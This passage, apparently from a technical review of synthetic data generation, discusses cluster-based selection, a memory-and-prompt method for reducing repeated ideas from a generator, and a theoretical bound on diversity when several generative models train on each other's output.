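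The experiment covers only one round of selection. Over repeated rounds, the clusters would protect diversity only if they stayed fixed, because a program set to find ten clusters will find ten in any pool. If only speed problems were left, the program would divide them into ten groups, and selection would draw equally from each. Sorting new examples into clusters based on the original seeds would avoid this, and an empty cluster would then mean that a topic had disappeared.

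### Generators that remember earlier batches

Selection is limited to what the generator writes, and a generator with no memory of earlier batches tends to repeat itself. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5 mini for five ideas at a time in 200 separate calls. In the last 50 batches, 34% of exam questions closely resembled one from the first 50 batches, as did 8.4% of creative writing prompts and an average of 5.6% of ideas about sustainable packaging over three runs.

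Their method adds a memory, a filter and a changing prompt. The memory stores an embedding of each accepted idea and rejects any new idea whose cosine similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.85. The filter uses the generator to estimate how likely another model would be to produce the same idea, and discards ideas rated at 10% or more. Each new prompt lists recent ideas, crowded areas and neglected categories, and includes one of four kinds of instruction, used in rotation. One kind is to reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, such as the assumption that people throw packaging away.

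The share of late repeats fell to zero in all three subjects. This was almost certain to happen, because the memory rejects ideas using the same embeddings and threshold as the test. Rejecting near-duplicates without the other changes also gave zero. When Lingo and Chhajer repeated the packaging test with a different embedding model, the unaided generator's repeat rate in one run was only 0.8%, so by that measure there were few repeats to prevent.

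The number of distinct clusters among the packaging ideas shows the prompt's contribution more clearly. The full method produced 17 or 18 clusters in each of three runs, while the unaided generator produced 2, 14 and 17. Rejecting duplicates alone gave 9 in a single run. These counts depend on the settings. When the program accepted clusters of only three ideas, the unaided generator had more clusters than the full method. The full method also scored higher on a combined measure of novelty, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

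The filter shows how easily a model's ratings of its own work can become useless. Without instructions about rarity, the generator rated 85% of its packaging ideas as too obvious to pass. Once the prompt asked for ideas below 10%, every discarded idea was rejected as a duplicate, so the filter removed practically nothing. The generator may have written rarer ideas or just reported lower numbers. Its ratings barely correlated with how typical an idea was of the whole set (−0.065).

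Generation cost about 50 cents per 1,000 candidates, but the loss of examples can matter more than the money. Lingo and Chhajer trained small classifiers to predict an idea's category. When they used only a few large categories of exam questions, classifiers trained on the unaided generator's 355 examples scored 83.8%, while those trained on the full method's 54 examples scored 12.7%. Raising the similarity threshold to 0.90 produced 164 examples and a score of 44.9%. On packaging, the full method scored slightly higher than the unaided generator, at 19.3% compared with 17.1%.

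The exam result probably exaggerates the value of repetitive data. Each classifier's training and test examples came from the same synthetic set, so if that set was repetitive, the test would contain near-copies of training examples. Testing on human-written exam questions would be fairer.

This method addresses repetition but doesn't check whether an idea is good. R-Diverse's memory serves a similar purpose but compares skills instead of subject matter, which suits maths problems better. In a loop with a judge, a memory would also limit exact copying of an example that the judge scores highly. It would do little against a tone or phrase that the judge scores highly, because two problems on different subjects can share it and still have embeddings that are far apart.

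### Several models that train on each other

Using several generators adds variety, as Schaffelder and Gatt found, but the variety may not last if the models then train on each other's output. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analysed a network in which each model repeatedly trains on its own real data plus λ times as much synthetic data from itself and the others. They measured diversity as the variance between the models' average outputs, which does not capture variety within one model's output.

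Assume that all the models use the same λ, that data flows equally in both directions, and that every model reproduces its training mixture on average. Then

diversity of outputs ≤ diversity of real data ÷ (1 + λμ)².

Here μ measures how well connected the network is. It is 0 if some models exchange nothing with the rest, and 1 if every model draws equally on all the models.

If four models share everything equally and use as much synthetic data as real, μ and λ are both 1, and the models' outputs can have at most a quarter of the variance of their real data. If the models instead form two pairs, and each takes 45% of its synthetic data from itself, 45% from its partner and 5% from each model in the other pair, μ is 0.2 and the limit rises to 69%. Most of the remaining variance would be between the pairs.

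The experiments used four image generators, three of which had real data from only a few CIFAR-10 classes. The generators generally became more alike with denser connections and a larger share of synthetic data. Isolated generators were an exception, but Wei and colleagues attribute the differences between them to instability. Image quality fell as the synthetic share rose in every network they tested for stability, so a large difference between models isn't always a good sign.

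The study did not use a judge, so it doesn't show how to prevent exploitation of one, and it reports no improvement in the data. It does give a reason to limit exchange between separate pools or models, although good examples would then spread more slowly. The models in the analysis stay different because they keep receiving different real data. Separate pools filtered by the same judge lack that source of difference, so selection will push them towards the same kinds of examples even with no exchange between them.
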